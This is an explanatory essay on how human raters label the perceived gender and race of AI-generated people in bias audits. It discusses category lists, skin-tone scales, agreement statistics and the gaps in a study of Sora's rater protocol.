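# How Human Raters Label the Perceived Gender and Race of AI-Generated People

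## What is measured when people label generated people

Text-to-image and text-to-video generators are AI systems that turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture or short clip. Researchers study how these systems depict people, such as how often a generated engineer looks like a woman or a generated lawyer looks Black. They commonly ask human viewers to record the gender and race they see in the outputs, then compare the counts with a standard, such as the make-up of the actual workforce.

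In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) used the prompt "A video of the face of a doctor on a gray background" to make 30 videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The prompt names no gender or race, but a video of a face shows a jaw, a hairline and a skin colour, and most viewers will read a gender and a race from these. The study's viewers saw a man in more than 27 of the 30 videos, so they saw a woman in at most two, or under 7%. Among doctors working in the United States in 2024, 36.7% were women, which would be equivalent to 11 of the 30 videos. Because the prompt doesn't specify a gender, the study counts the genders that Sora supplied.

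### Perception and identity

When people label the gender of 30 generated doctors in videos, a study can record only how they interpret the figures' appearance. A generated figure doesn't exist outside the video and has no gender identity, so no fact could make "woman" the wrong answer. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues argue in *Stable Bias* (2023) that such figures have no inherent gender or ethnicity, only features that viewers interpret as social markers. The terms *perceived gender* and *perceived race* therefore refer to the category a viewer assigns from appearance, not to anyone's identity.

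A photograph, unlike a generated image, shows a real person who could in principle be asked their gender. A viewer who labels a photograph of a woman "man" is mistaken, even if every other viewer would do the same. Kay, Matuszek and Munson studied Google's image search in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015). For "firefighter", a majority of viewers agreed on the gender in only 64% of the images, largely because most of the images showed dark silhouettes in uniform. Some viewers often labelled these male anyway. Those labels were right or wrong, because each silhouette was a real person. If a generator had produced the same silhouettes, there would be no person for the labels to be right or wrong about, and the only finding would be that viewers disagreed.

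In the study *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), four language models invented workers in 41 occupations and stated each worker's gender and race. Because the text states these categories, nobody has to perceive them. A generated picture comes with no such labels and does not depict a real person.

Could the prompt supply the true answer, at least when it names a gender? Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, tried such prompts and had software classify the results. With the image generator Stable Diffusion, 24% of the images for "a female police officer" came out as male, and 60% of those for "a male administrative assistant" came out as female. One would not want to correct these labels to fit the prompt. The prompt is a request, and an image that looks like a man to everybody is evidence that the generator did not follow it. (Some of the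 mismatches may of course be the software's errors, in the sense that human viewers would have answered differently.)

Agreement among viewers does not create a true answer. In the human part of their study, Naik and Nushi treated a label as "ground-truth" if at least two of three viewers chose it. The term is standard in machine learning, but here it can only mean "what most of these viewers saw". Researchers can therefore ask how far viewers of generated people agree with each other, and whether a different set of viewers would have answered the same way, but they cannot score viewers for accuracy.

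Labels should record how viewers perceive the figure, with as little influence as possible from what they expect of the job. A viewer who writes "man" under a silhouette because firefighters are usually men is reporting a belief about firefighters, not something the generator depicted. Kay and colleagues saw a similar risk with search results for "hairdresser". Most showed a hairdresser with a client, and they considered asking viewers whether the person in question had the job. They dropped the occupation instead, because viewers would have had to judge whether someone of that gender could be a hairdresser, and their stereotypes would have ended up in the data.

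### The basic terms

A rater is a person who looks at a generated image or video and records what they perceive. A label is the recorded answer for one attribute of one generated person, whether it comes from one rater or combines the answers of several. Researchers usually combine answers by majority vote, using the label that more than half of the raters chose. An abstention is an answer that assigns none of the listed categories because the rater cannot tell, usually worded "can't answer" or "unsure" in questionnaires.

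The measured share is the proportion of generated people that carry the label of a given group:

measured share of women = items with the label "woman" ÷ items that count

Researchers need to state rules for which items count. An image without a person in it presumably should not count, but it is harder to decide whether to include an image whose raters could not agree. The reference share is the proportion researchers compare the measured share with. For the Sora doctors, they could use the 36.7% from labour statistics or 50%, which represents equal shares. If two of the 30 videos show women, the measured share is about 30 percentage points below the workforce figure and 43 below equal shares. If 11 of the 30 showed women, the measured share would match the workforce figure but still be 13 points below equal shares.

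The word "bias" has no meaning here until someone has chosen and defended a reference share. In *Perceptions in Pixels*, Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) require any claim of bias to use a normatively defensible baseline. Naik and Nushi use labour statistics but warn that matching them does not make a generator fair, since the real distribution is itself the product of bias. In their view, a match shows only that the generator does not make that bias worse.

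Labour statistics are also based on identity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics takes its figures from a household survey in which people report their own sex and race or those of someone they live with. The share measured in generated images is based on how strangers perceive a face. For gender, the two measures are probably close in most occupations. There is less reason to expect this for race, because people who report the same race can look quite different to a stranger.

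### From image search to video generators

Kay and colleagues used this method on photographs before image generators existed. In July 2013 they downloaded the top 100 Google image results for each of 96 occupations and had three raters say whether each image showed women, men, children or people of unknown gender. They kept the majority label and dropped images without one. They also removed some occupations, for instance those with too few people in the results ("dishwasher" mostly returned machines), which left 45. They then compared the share of women in the images with labour statistics. Their statistical model predicted a measured share of about 45% for an occupation in which women hold half the jobs, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.9% to 48.2%. The gap could be much larger for single occupations. Women were 11% of the people in the results for "CEO" and 27% of American chief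 executives, according to the University of Washington's press release on the study, *Who's a CEO?* (2015).

Later audits of online images kept most of this method, with some changes. *Measuring Gender Inequalities of German Professions on Wikipedia* (2017) let raters answer "Gender is not recognizable", an early example of allowing them to abstain. Pew Research Center (2018) replaced raters with a machine vision algorithm, which it ran on more than 10,000 search results for 105 jobs. In *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019), Celis and Keswani collected new search results for 96 occupations and asked raters about skin tone as well as gender. They again used three answers per image and took the majority label. Metaxa and colleagues added race in *An Image of Society* (2021). They found that the results showed 42% women for a field that was 50% women, and 16% people of colour for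 an occupation that was 22% people of colour. They saw little improvement on gender since the work of Kay and colleagues.

Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022), in *DALL-Eval*, tested image generators with prompts such as "a person who works as a nurse" for 83 professions. They generated nine images per prompt and used equal shares as the reference. They measured skin tone instead of race because inferring someone's racial identity from appearance can be wrong. Naik and Nushi followed the older audits more closely, using three raters per image and labour statistics as the reference. They also compared the generators with image search, and the generators did worse. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 produced almost no images of women for "CEO" and "computer programmer". A year later, *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reported that Stable Diffusion XL, too, depicted doctors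 mostly as men.

The top 100 search results for a query are a fixed set, roughly the same for every user that week, and raters can label all of them. A generator produces new output each time, so thirty videos are a sample from an unlimited supply, and the share measured in them is an estimate of the generator's tendency. Both the number of videos and the choice of raters introduce error into that estimate, and adding more videos does not make up for having too few raters, or the reverse.

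The first studies of video generators show how much this can matter. For *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025), Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues gave Sora twelve prompts, ten times each, and counted the genders in the videos. They describe the result for "A doctor working" as somewhat balanced, though their discussion later lists doctors among the roles that Sora linked mostly to men. A year later, Sun and colleagues reported men in more than 90% of doctor videos. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, because if Sora produced a man 90% of the time, only about 1% of ten-video sets would contain six men or fewer. The wording of the prompts doesn't explain it either, since Sun and colleagues found that adding "working" shifted the videos further towards men. Sora may have changed between the studies, or the labelling may have differed. Nadeem and colleagues do not report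 who judged the videos, how many people did so, or how they handled unclear figures, so it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

### Why people do the labelling

Software can label faces far faster than raters can, and several of the studies above use it. The main reason to use people anyway is that their perceptions are what the study measures. Bias in pictures matters largely because of how the pictures affect viewers, which Kay and colleagues also tested. They asked participants what percentage of people in an occupation were women, waited two weeks, showed them search results with an altered gender balance, and asked again. On average, the altered results accounted for about 7% of the second answer. This effect is small and was measured only moments after the viewing, but any effect depends on who the viewers took the people in the images to be.

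Human raters are also needed to check automated methods. Cho and colleagues compared their detectors with human judgements for this reason, and Sun and colleagues' study of Sora shows that an automated measure can miss a gender imbalance that human labels reveal. Their main measure uses no labels. A model called CLIP converts each video into a list of numbers, and the researchers calculate whether the doctor videos are closer to videos of men or to videos of women. The effect size for doctors was −0.04, which is practically no association with either gender, although raters had seen a man nearly every time. Sun and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to features such as occupational clothing, which the doctor videos share with neither comparison set. When they compared the doctor videos with videos of "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" instead, the effect size rose above 0.8, which counts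 as large.

Some researchers prefer not to categorize people by their looks. Luccioni and colleagues generated 2,040 images from prompts that named various genders and ethnicities, had software sort them into 24 groups by visual similarity, and checked which groups the images for 146 professions fell into. This procedure doesn't assign a gender or race to any image. It can show that the images for one profession vary less than those for another, or are concentrated in a few groups, but finding out how many of 30 doctors a viewer would take for women requires someone to watch the videos and label them.

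## A complete protocol: three raters labelling Sora videos

Sun and colleagues gave raters two separate tasks. In one, raters filled in a short questionnaire about 30 videos of people in everyday scenes, such as a lawyer reviewing documents. In the other, they counted the men and the European Americans in the plain videos, which show only a face on a gray background. Both tasks checked the study's automated score, so Sun and colleagues describe them briefly and mostly in appendices. The version published in conference proceedings in July 2026 omits those appendices, so it includes the results but not the procedure.

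### The order of the questions

Three raters judged each video independently. They first answered a screening question about whether the video showed a recognisable person, and they also said whether the video matched its prompt. Raters who saw a person then recorded that person's perceived gender and race. They could choose a listed category, "Other" if the person appeared to belong to an unlisted category, or "Can't answer" to abstain. A majority vote decided the label.

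It makes sense to ask about the person first, because the prompt "A postal service worker driving a mail truck" could easily produce a clip of a truck with no visible driver. A rater who had to pick a gender anyway would have only the job title to go on. The question about the prompt catches a different failure, such as when a prompt for a librarian produces a clear view of a student reading. Raters could easily label the student's gender, but the student should not count as a librarian.

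Asking the match question before the gender question could bias the gender labels. Raters need to know the prompt to judge whether a video matches it, so they presumably read "airline pilot" before they recorded a gender. Kay and colleagues dropped "hairdresser" from their study of image search to keep that kind of expectation out of the labels. The job title probably matters little when the face is clear, but it could influence the answer when a pilot is wearing a headset and seen from behind. Moving the match question to the end would avoid the problem with no drawback, as long as the prompt stays hidden until then.

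Some of the scenes also contain more than one person. Six of the 30 prompts mention somebody else who might be in view: a first officer, a trainee, a customer, a jury and, in two prompts, students. The raters had to give the gender and race of "the individual", but Sun and colleagues do not report how raters knew which person to label. In a cockpit with two people in similar uniforms, three careful raters could still label different people.

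### Thirty realistic scenes

The researchers added the everyday scenes because few real users would ask for a face on a gray background. They chose four occupations and two awards, each of which they expected to go with a particular gender, a particular race or both, and wrote five prompts for each. Every set of five includes the person eating lunch. With one video per prompt, this gives 30 videos. The two awards count towards both gender and race, so each of the four groups has ten videos:

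| Expected perception | Occupations and awards | Videos | Answers from three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| European American | Lawyer, Nobel Physics Prize laureate | 10 | 30 |
| African American | Postal service worker, Nobel Peace Prize laureate | 10 | 30 |
| Man | Airline pilot, Nobel Physics Prize laureate | 10 | 30 |
| Woman | Librarian, Nobel Peace Prize laureate | 10 | 30 |

Sun and colleagues report that the raters' labels matched the expected association in over 90% of the videos in the European American group. If that group has ten videos, "over 90%" must mean all ten, since nine would be exactly 90%. (The percentage may instead count individual answers, in which case 28 out of 30 would be 93%.) The 95% confidence interval for ten out of ten extends down to about 69%. Estimates for a single occupation are even less certain. If all five librarians looked like women, Sora's true share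 of women among librarians could be as low as 48%.

The paper reports no percentage for the African American group. It says that the plain videos had shown a low to negligible association and that the raters' labels gave "a similar result". A reader cannot tell whether the raters saw two or six Black people in those ten videos.

Fleiss' kappa, which equals 1 when raters agree on every item and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce, was 0.83 for race and 1 for gender. The 0.83 appears in the same sentence as the result for the European American group, but it must cover a more mixed set than those ten videos, perhaps the 20 videos in the two race groups or all 30. When nearly all the labels are the same, chance alone would produce nearly complete agreement, so even one different label can make kappa very low. If 29 of the 30 answers for the ten videos were "European American"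 and one was something else, kappa would be −0.03, even though the raters had agreed completely on nine of the videos.

On 20 videos, a kappa of 0.83 could reflect very few disagreements. If the raters used only two race labels, chose "African American" in 16 of their 60 answers, and split two to one on two videos, kappa would be 0.83. With the same totals, one more rater disagreeing on a third video would lower it to 0.74, so I would not read much into the second decimal place.

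For gender, a kappa of 1 means that all three raters gave the same answer on every video the coefficient covers. Unless the researchers removed abstentions before the calculation, it also means that no rater abstained on a video that another rater labelled. This is strong agreement for scenes that include a pilot on the radio in mid-flight, but the sample is again small. If the coefficient covers 20 videos, raters might still disagree on as many as 14% of videos in a larger set.

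More videos would have narrowed these ranges, but more raters would not have helped much. Labelling probably didn't limit the number of videos, since the clips last five seconds and a rater who spends 20 seconds on each can finish 30 in ten minutes. Generating the videos took more work because Sora had no public programming interface at the time. The researchers typed in the prompts by hand and downloaded the results, 3,660 videos for the main study alone.

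### Counting men in the plain videos

The counting task was much larger, covering the main study's 720 plain videos, 30 for each of 17 occupations and seven awards. Raters followed the same instructions as in the questionnaire and counted how many people in each set of 30 videos they perceived as men and how many as European American. Sun and colleagues then compared these counts with the automated score.

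To compute that score, they ran CLIP on one frame per quarter-second, 20 per video, and averaged the results. For each doctor video, they took its average similarity to 30 videos of men and subtracted its average similarity to 30 videos of women. The effect size, *d*, is the mean of these differences divided by their standard deviation. A positive *d* means the doctor videos are, on average, more similar to the videos of men than to those of women. No formula converts a *d* of 0.4 into a number of men out of 30.

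The researchers therefore checked only the direction. A positive effect size for gender should go with "a higher number of men", which presumably means more men than women. This test is lenient because a set with 16 men and a set with 30 men both pass if *d* is above zero, and a score with no connection to gender would pass about half the time. For race, even the direction is ambiguous. If raters saw 12 European Americans, ten Asian people and eight African Americans in a set, European Americans would outnumber African Americans, the only other group in the automated comparison, but would still be a minority of the set. With 24 counts and 24 effect sizes for each attribute, the researchers could have calculated a correlation, as they did between the effect sizes and labour statistics, to test whether the score rises as raters see more men.

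According to Sun and colleagues, the directions matched for the occupations and awards with significant biases. The limit to significant biases matters because engineers and software developers showed the same mismatch as doctors, with raters seeing men in more than 27 of the 30 videos but effect sizes that were only small to medium. The main text places all three effect sizes between 0 and 0.5, but an appendix figure gives −0.04 for doctors. Taken literally, the minus sign puts the doctor videos slightly closer to the videos of women, so the directions would not match. This would not contradict the claim, because the effect for doctors is too small to be significant.

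The occupational clothing that Sun and colleagues cite to explain the mismatch does not quite account for it alone. The score depends only on the difference between two similarities, and a white coat that resembles neither comparison set should lower both by about the same amount. To offset a man's face, the coat or some other detail has to have a higher CLIP similarity to the videos of women than to those of men. Sun and colleagues do call the clothing "gender-coded", which fits this reading.

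Their follow-up test, which used male and female doctors as the comparison sets, produced a large effect size. This is good evidence that something connected with the occupation had distorted the original score. It doesn't show that clothing was the cause, because naming the occupation in the comparison prompts also changes people's glasses, hair and apparent age. The researchers ran the test for all three occupations but report the new effect size only for doctors. A more direct test of clothing would be to crop the videos to the face, or to prompt for doctors in ordinary clothes, and see whether the score changes.

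### What the authors left out

Sun and colleagues do not report who the raters were. Three people may have labelled everything, or a larger pool may have taken turns, and the raters may have been paid strangers, students or the researchers themselves. Raters who know that a study is about gender bias, and which occupations it expects to be male, may label differently from strangers who see one clip at a time. Sun and colleagues also do not report the raters' countries, gender or race, which could affect the race labels in particular. For the counting task, they do not state how many people counted each set or how they combined different counts.

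The list of race categories is missing too. The analysis compares European Americans with African Americans, but the raters may have had a longer list. If all three thought a doctor looked Chinese, they would have chosen "Asian" if the list included it and "Other" if it didn't. The number of European Americans would be the same either way, so readers can't tell from it who the remaining people were.

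The researchers do not report how often raters chose "Other" or "Can't answer", or whether they pooled the two. Pooling would combine a confident judgement with an admission that the rater could not tell. They also do not explain what they did when no answer had a majority. With three raters and at least four possible answers, one person can easily receive "European American", "Other" and "Can't answer". The gender kappa of 1 rules out such a split in the videos it covers, unless the researchers removed abstentions first, but the race kappa of 0.83 does not rule it out.

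Raters can also disagree on the screening question. If one rater sees no recognisable person in a dim cockpit and the other two do, only those two answer the question about gender. If they agree, their label has a majority both of those who answered and of the original three. If they disagree, no label has a majority. The paper does not report whether this happened, or whether the researchers kept videos that showed a person but did not match the prompt.

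These gaps affect even the clearest result. "More than 27" men out of 30 leaves up to two videos per set that could show women or people whose gender the raters could not agree on. For doctors, the conclusion holds either way, since a set that matched the workforce would show 11 women. It is less certain for engineers. Women hold 14.5% of engineering jobs, which corresponds to about four videos in 30, and a generator that showed women at that rate on average would still produce two or fewer in about one set out of six.

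A table with one row for each rater and video could settle much of this. Sun and colleagues link to a public repository for their code and data, which is the place to look for the raters' individual answers before reusing the figures. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), a launch announcement that the company later updated, the Sora product has been unavailable since April 26, 2026, so new raters would have to label the saved videos rather than new ones. They would also need a list of categories first.

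## Choosing the gender and race categories

Raters can only report groups that are on their list of answers. If a generator never depicted an Indian doctor, raters who had to choose between "European American" and "African American" could not show this, however many videos they watched. A longer list could reveal this omission, but raters agree less on some long lists. The available answers can also change which race people assign to the same face.

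*Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) measured how much agreement depends on the categories. Its dataset, PHASE, contains 18,889 photographs from the internet, and three raters labeled each of the 35,347 people in them. These people were real, but raters labeled them much as they would generated people, by looking at a cropped picture of a stranger and choosing an answer from a list. They could also answer "unsure" to any question. The table covers the 26,514 people in the larger part of the dataset.

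| Attribute | Answers besides "unsure" | All three raters agreed | At least two agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 92.5% | 99.6% | 0.89 |
| Race or ethnicity | 8 | 50.9% | 90.1% | 0.41 |
| Skin tone, six types | 6 | 27.1% | 86.3% | 0.24 |
| Skin tone, merged into two | 2 | 80.0% | 99.4% | 0.59 |

Agreement seems to depend more on how distinct the categories look than on how many there are. Raters agreed better on eight ethnic groups than on six skin tones. They also agreed better on what a person was doing (0.65) than on the person's age group (0.44), although the list of activities was about twice as long. Skin tones are harder to tell apart than activities such as eating and dancing because each tone shades into the next.

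### Man and woman, feminine and masculine

If raters can choose "man" or "woman", researchers can compare the share of each directly with labour statistics, and raters seldom disagree. Some researchers ask about traits instead. Wan and Chang (2024), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, had OpenAI's DALL-E 3 draw two people at a time, such as a chief executive and an assistant. They asked three raters whether each figure, for example the CEO on the left, showed "feminine or masculine traits", and the raters could answer "Feminine", "Masculine" or "Cannot Identify". Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between raters, was between 0.88 and 0.92, about the same as for "man" and "woman" in PHASE.

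Asking about traits is attractive because it concerns something in the picture and doesn't suggest that the figure has a gender of its own. But "masculine" can describe clothes and bearing as well as the kind of person wearing them. A rater might see a generated executive with cropped hair and a dark suit, take her for a woman, and still answer "Masculine". High agreement doesn't rule this out, because all three raters could interpret the question in the same way. Wan and Chang compare the percentage of feminine figures with the percentage of women in each occupation, which only works if asking about feminine traits and asking about women would identify the same figures. The two questions probably would for most images. An inexpensive, direct test would put each question to a separate group of raters, using the same pictures.

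If the aim is to compare the images with the workforce, it is safer to ask raters whether the person looks like a man or a woman. A separate question about feminine and masculine style could then reveal patterns that the share of women doesn't capture, such as a generator drawing its female executives in men's suits.

Neither wording has an answer for a figure who looks like both or neither. In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) gave three image generators prompts that named transgender, non-binary and other identities. They noticed that the transgender people in the images often combined features that viewers regard as feminine and masculine, such as long hair and a beard. With only two answers, one rater may go by the beard and another by the hair, and the data will show a disagreement although both saw the same features. If raters can abstain, they may choose "Cannot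 Identify", the same answer they would give for a silhouette, so the data would not distinguish the two.

A third answer such as "mixed or neutral appearance" would separate these cases. "Non-binary" would be a worse name for it because that word describes identity, and many non-binary people look like men or women to a stranger. Raters would be counting people who look androgynous. That count would not measure how often a generator depicts non-binary people, and probably no label based on appearance could.

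Ungless and colleagues instead put the identity in the prompt and asked their six annotators about other features, such as nudity, flags and how realistic the image looked. About 12% of the images for trans identities contained nudity, significantly more than for prompts like "woman" that didn't mention trans status. Gender labels would not have revealed this difference, even if they were perfectly accurate. For ordinary occupation prompts, raters would probably choose a third gender option rarely, so including it has little downside, but researchers should not rely on it alone to study how generators treat gender minorities.

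### Which races to list

The shortest race lists have two groups. The study of Sora compared European Americans with African Americans, and Ungless and colleagues asked whether anyone in the image was "non-white". Asking this can reveal that a generator shows almost only White people, but it cannot distinguish a generator that shows people of many races from one that shows only White and East Asian people.

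Garcia and colleagues used the seven groups of FairFace, a dataset of labelled faces, and added "Other": Black, East Asian, Indian, Latino, Middle Eastern, Southeast Asian and White. This list can reveal a missing group that a shorter one would hide, provided the sample is large enough. In the smaller part of PHASE, 2,231 photographs showed only people labelled White, while 16 showed only people labelled Southeast Asian. If 3% of a generator's doctors looked Southeast Asian, a set of 30 videos would contain none of them about 40% of the time. Using seven groups therefore requires many more videos than using two. Raters also agree less when there are seven groups, and the kappa of 0.41 may overstate their agreement. Nearly three quarters of the PHASE raters were American, and Garcia and colleagues suspect that their similar backgrounds raised the agreement.

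Census categories are useful because researchers can compare their results with published shares. For example, they can merge the East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian labels to match a published figure for Asian workers. "Latino" is harder to match because American labour statistics treat Hispanic origin separately from race. A Hispanic worker also counts as White, Black or another race in those statistics, but a rater who may give only one answer has to choose between "Latino" and "Black". The census has let people report more than one race since 2000, according to JBHE's *White and Black Children Categorize Racially Ambiguous Faces Differently* (2023). A questionnaire could let raters do the same.

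The categories raters can choose from can change how they label a face. Tskhay and Rule (2015) blended an average White face into an average Black face in steps of 5% and asked Americans to classify the results. Participants who chose between "White" and "Black" switched to "Black" when the Black face made up about 42% of the blend, while those who chose between "Hispanic" and "Black" switched at about 52%. A face that was 45% Black would therefore usually be labeled "Black" with the first pair of options and "Hispanic" with the second.

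No Hispanic face had gone into those blends, so the participants may have just been choosing the closest option from an inadequate list. Tskhay and Rule therefore ran another experiment with options that could accurately describe any face. Some participants chose between "White" and "Not White", and others between "Black" and "Not Black". As the blends went from White to Black, the first group stopped calling the faces White well before the second group started calling them Black. Participants saw the faces in between as neither, a judgment they cannot record in a study that offers only "White" and "Black".

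In *Black + White = Not White*, Chen, Pauker and colleagues (2018) asked 41 students to sort photographs of real people by race into as many groups as they liked, without a list of categories. For eight people of mixed Black and White ancestry, 43% of the labels were "Latino", 17% "Middle Eastern", 10% "Black", 8% "Multiracial" and 6% "White". The remaining labels were "Indian", "Asian" and "other or unknown". *Other Than the Sum* reports the same tendency when participants can write any answer they like. Chen and colleagues conclude that offering only "Black" and "White" leads researchers to overestimate how often people see such faces as Black. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Hypodescent Patterns* (Young, Sanchez and colleagues, 2021) analysed 55 results on how people classify mixed-race and racially ambiguous people, and found that the answer options were among the factors that affected the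 results.

Suppose a generator produces 30 lawyers, of whom 20 look clearly White, four clearly Black and six mixed. If raters can answer only "White" or "Black" and call four of the six mixed faces Black, the measured share of Black lawyers is 8 out of 30, or 27%. If raters can also answer "Latino" or "Middle Eastern" and they behave like the students, they will call about one in ten of the mixed faces Black, and the share will be roughly 15%. Compared with a reference share of 20%, Black lawyers would be overrepresented with the first list of categories and underrepresented with the second.

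The effect is much smaller for faces that fit a category well. The students put 88% of the Black faces under "Black" and 92% of the White faces under "White". The photographs also hid people's hair, a strong cue that generated people normally have. The list therefore affects a study more when the generator produces many ambiguous faces. Before choosing a list, researchers could show raters a small sample with an empty text box and see which words they write.

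One option is to offer "multiracial" as a category. Only 8% of the students' labels for the mixed faces used the term, but it was the most common choice in earlier experiments that offered it as an answer. Chen and Hamilton (2012) found that people used it less when they were hurried or distracted, and raters who are paid by the item are often hurried. Another option is to ask about each group separately. *Black + White = Black* asked participants to judge faces as Black or not Black and as White or not White, so the same face could be both. This takes more questions, but it doesn't force raters to choose between two groups when they see both.

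Giving raters a longer list of categories doesn't prevent the job shown in an image from influencing their labels. *Looking the Part* reports that stereotypes triggered by context can change the race people perceive, and more so when the face is ambiguous. A suit or uniform may therefore influence labels most for ambiguous faces, which are also the faces for which the choice of categories matters most.

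### Skin tone instead of race

Some researchers record skin tone because it seems more objective than race. Skin tone can show things that race labels don't, for example that nearly all the Black women a generator depicts have light skin. But an East Asian doctor and a White doctor can have the same skin tone, so a generator could leave out East Asian people altogether without changing the skin tone results.

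The Fitzpatrick scale, which Garcia and colleagues used, comes from dermatology and was designed to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It has six types. The first version had four, and types V and VI were added later to cover people with darker skin, but critics still consider the scale skewed towards light skin. The Monk scale has ten tones. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed it to represent a wider range of people, and Google released it in 2022.

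All three raters in PHASE chose the same skin type, out of six, for only 27.1% of people, and for about one person in seven no two raters agreed. Garcia and colleagues then merged the labels into "lighter" (Types 1 to 3) and "darker" (Types 4 to 6), without having the photographs rated again. Full agreement rose to 80.0% because, for 53% of the people, the raters had chosen different types within the same merged group. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rose less, to 0.59, because most of the people had light skin. The published figures imply that two raters picked at random would agree on about 86% of the merged labels, but chance alone would produce about 67% agreement.

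The merger also removes differences that researchers studying bias may want to measure. Imagine that 20 of 100 generated nurses have the darkest skin, Type 6, and that a new version of the generator lightens all 20 to Type 4. Viewers would notice, but the share of "darker" nurses would still be 20%. A change from Type 3 to Type 4 is only half as large, yet it would move a nurse from one group to the other. In PHASE, the merged figures don't show that nearly half of the people, 47.1%, were Type 2.

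Collecting finer labels and merging them afterwards is better, because researchers can then report both the detailed and the merged labels. If they offer raters only two answers, they cannot recover the detail later.

The low kappa for six types also overstates how much the raters disagreed. Fleiss' kappa treats a choice between Types 2 and 3 as a complete disagreement, just like a choice between Types 1 and 6. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) used the intraclass correlation instead, which penalises near misses only lightly. Trained raters in five countries applied the ten-tone Monk scale to 86,809 faces in everyday photographs, and the correlation within each country was between 0.875 and 0.91. The training and the pictures also differed, so these figures don't show that ten tones are easier to rate than six, but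 they suggest that raters can tell lighter people from darker ones quite reliably even when they don't choose the same tone. A generator's average skin tone is therefore a more reliable result than the number of people with exactly Type 3.

Raters in different countries can still differ consistently in the skin tones they choose. In a smaller test by Schumann and colleagues, five photographers in India tended to place one model at tones 3 to 5 on a ten-tone scale, while five in the United States tended to choose 5 to 7. If a study grouped tones 1 to 5 as "lighter" and 6 to 10 as "darker", the same person could be labeled "lighter" by raters in India and "darker" by raters in the United States.

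### How the scale looks to the rater

*Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested whether the design of the scale affects the answers. The researchers recruited 160 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and kept 153 after removing incomplete work. Most were White, so they added 12 people through their own contacts, but 78% of the final 165 were still White.

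Each participant was assigned to one of eight conditions, which combined two scales (Fitzpatrick or Monk), two orders (light to dark or dark to light) and two kinds of image. The images were either portraits or medical photographs of skin conditions, which showed at most part of a face. Each participant rated six images by marking a range of tones, rather than a single tone, on a continuous slider. They marked the lower end first, with the scale's colours displayed underneath. Barrett and colleagues measured how much the ranges differed between participants and how wide each participant's range was. They took the width as a sign of uncertainty.

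Only the kind of image significantly affected agreement between participants, who agreed more on the portraits (p = 0.0015 and p = 0.0029 for the two ends of the range). The order of the scale affected individual uncertainty (p = 0.029). Participants tended to mark narrower ranges when the scale ran from dark to light, except when they used the Fitzpatrick scale with medical images. The type of scale had no significant effect of its own on agreement or uncertainty, but it interacted with the kind of image (p = 0.010), and uncertainty for portraits differed between the two scales (p = 0.024). The participants' own skin tone had no significant effect. The strongest trend, in which ratings shifted slightly towards the rater's own tone, explained 10% of the variation.

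Barrett and colleagues give p-values and plots for the effects of the design but no numerical effect sizes, so it is hard to say whether reversing a scale would change a study's conclusions. The experiment could also easily have missed a moderate difference between types of scale, because each of the eight conditions had only about 20 people. More importantly, the slider let everyone choose any point between the colours, so the experiment did not test whether raters who must pick one of ten tones agree less than raters who must pick one of six.

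Participants agreed more about skin tone in portraits than in pictures of skin disease. The two kinds of picture differ in more than the presence of a face, but Barrett and colleagues suggest that participants inferred a race from the face and then chose a skin tone to match. If so, part of the apparent agreement about skin tone is agreement about race, and skin tone is not the independent measure that researchers wanted. The problem would also apply to occupation studies, because the generated people in them nearly always have visible faces.

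### The objection to labelling by appearance

A more basic objection, whichever categories are on the list, is that labelling people by their looks treats social categories as visible facts. Barrett and colleagues explain that every society draws racial boundaries differently, and a rater who cannot ask the person has to rely on a personal view of where they lie. The dataset then records that view as a property of the person in the picture. Garcia and colleagues, citing Alex Hanna and colleagues, likewise call definitions of race ambiguous and subjective. A stranger can also get a person's gender wrong, and a list with only "man" and "woman" has no right answer for a non-binary person.

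Skin tone does not automatically avoid this. Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 computer vision papers that recorded skin tone and found four that used racial or ethnic terms to label the tones. One sorted people into "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks".

Researchers can ask real people to describe their own gender and race. Sony AI asked people to describe themselves for FHIBE, a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people for testing whether computer vision works equally well for everyone. *Introducing FHIBE* (Sony AI, 2025) presents the dataset as an alternative to images taken from the internet without consent. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that the people in the photographs gave their own pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, while annotators marked such things as the outline of the body and the position of the head. Quality checkers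 could see apparent skin tone in the picture, so they could replace an answer they thought was wrong, but they had to accept the pronouns people gave.

When studies of generated images are charged with misclassifying people, the usual defense is that a generated lawyer has no identity for a rater to get wrong. I think this defense succeeds against that charge. Schumann and colleagues make a similar distinction, saying that self-reports suit questions about how a system treats people with a given identity, while outside labels suit questions about perceived attributes, including those in generated images.

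This reply does not justify any particular list, however. If a list omits "Middle Eastern", the study will record no Middle Eastern people, and readers may mistake that for a finding about the generator. The reply is also weaker when researchers compare their labels with labour statistics, because those statistics cover real workers who described themselves. Suppose 10 of 100 workers have one Black and one White parent and report themselves as Black. If a generator copied all 100 faces perfectly and raters labelled those ten as the students in Chen and colleagues' experiment did, only about one of the ten would be labelled Black. The measured share of Black workers would be about nine percentage points too low, even though the generator had made no error.

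Finally, people can reuse labels outside the study that produced them. A company might train a classifier on the labels of generated people and then run it on photographs of job applicants, where the original objection applies in full. Garcia and colleagues prohibit malicious uses of PHASE but acknowledge that they cannot control how people use the labels after publication.

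## Writing the instructions and the labelling screen

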